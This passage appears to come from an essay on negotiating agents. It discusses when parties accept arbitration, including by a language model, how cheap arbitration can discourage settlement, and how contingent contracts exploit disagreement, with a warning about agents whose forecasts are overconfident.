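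An agent can propose an agreement to arbitrate without admitting weakness, and an overconfident agent will accept it for the same reason as a realistic one. But a rich defendant may refuse if it expects the plaintiff to run out of money before the trial. Either side may also refuse if it expects a worse result from the arbitrator than from the court. If the arbitrator is a language model that follows precedent more strictly than human judges, as GPT-4o did in Posner's experiment, a party relying on sympathy will prefer a human judge. The parties would also have to sign before testing the model on their own file, because a party that saw it was going to lose would back out.

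Cheap arbitration can also discourage settlement. If both sides know from the start that they will otherwise go to arbitration, at a total cost of $4,000, the largest forecast gap that allows a settlement falls from 30 percentage points to 4. Parties with forecasts of 60% and 40%, who would have settled to avoid a trial, will now arbitrate. If every dispute went to arbitration, the scheme would save money only if more than about 13% of them would otherwise have gone to trial. Studies cited by Babcock and colleagues found that most cases arbitrated under a compulsory program for car accidents in New Jersey would have settled anyway, and that the program had no appreciable effect on the cost of litigation. It may therefore be better for agents to suggest arbitration only after settlement talks have failed, although agents that expect this will have less reason to settle.

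Ordinary commercial deals can use disagreement in a similar way, through a *contingent contract*, in which the payment depends on what happens later. Suppose a supplier wants $90,000 for a machine because it is 90% sure the machine will meet an output target. The factory puts the chance at 10% and offers $70,000. They could agree on $65,000 now and another $30,000 if the machine meets the target. The supplier then expects to receive $92,000, and the factory expects to pay $68,000. Both must be able to verify whether the machine met the target, and the factory must not be able to avoid the second payment by running the machine badly.

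A principal should be more careful with this kind of contract than with arbitration. Replacing a trial with arbitration saves both firms money even if their forecasts are wrong, but under the machine contract a wrong forecast can lose a firm money. If the true chance of meeting the target is 20%, the supplier will receive only $71,000 on average for a machine it would not have sold for less than $90,000. An opponent who knows that an agent is overconfident could offer it a series of losing bets, and the agent would accept them all. Before letting an agent sign contingent contracts, a principal needs to know how often the agent's confident forecasts have come true.
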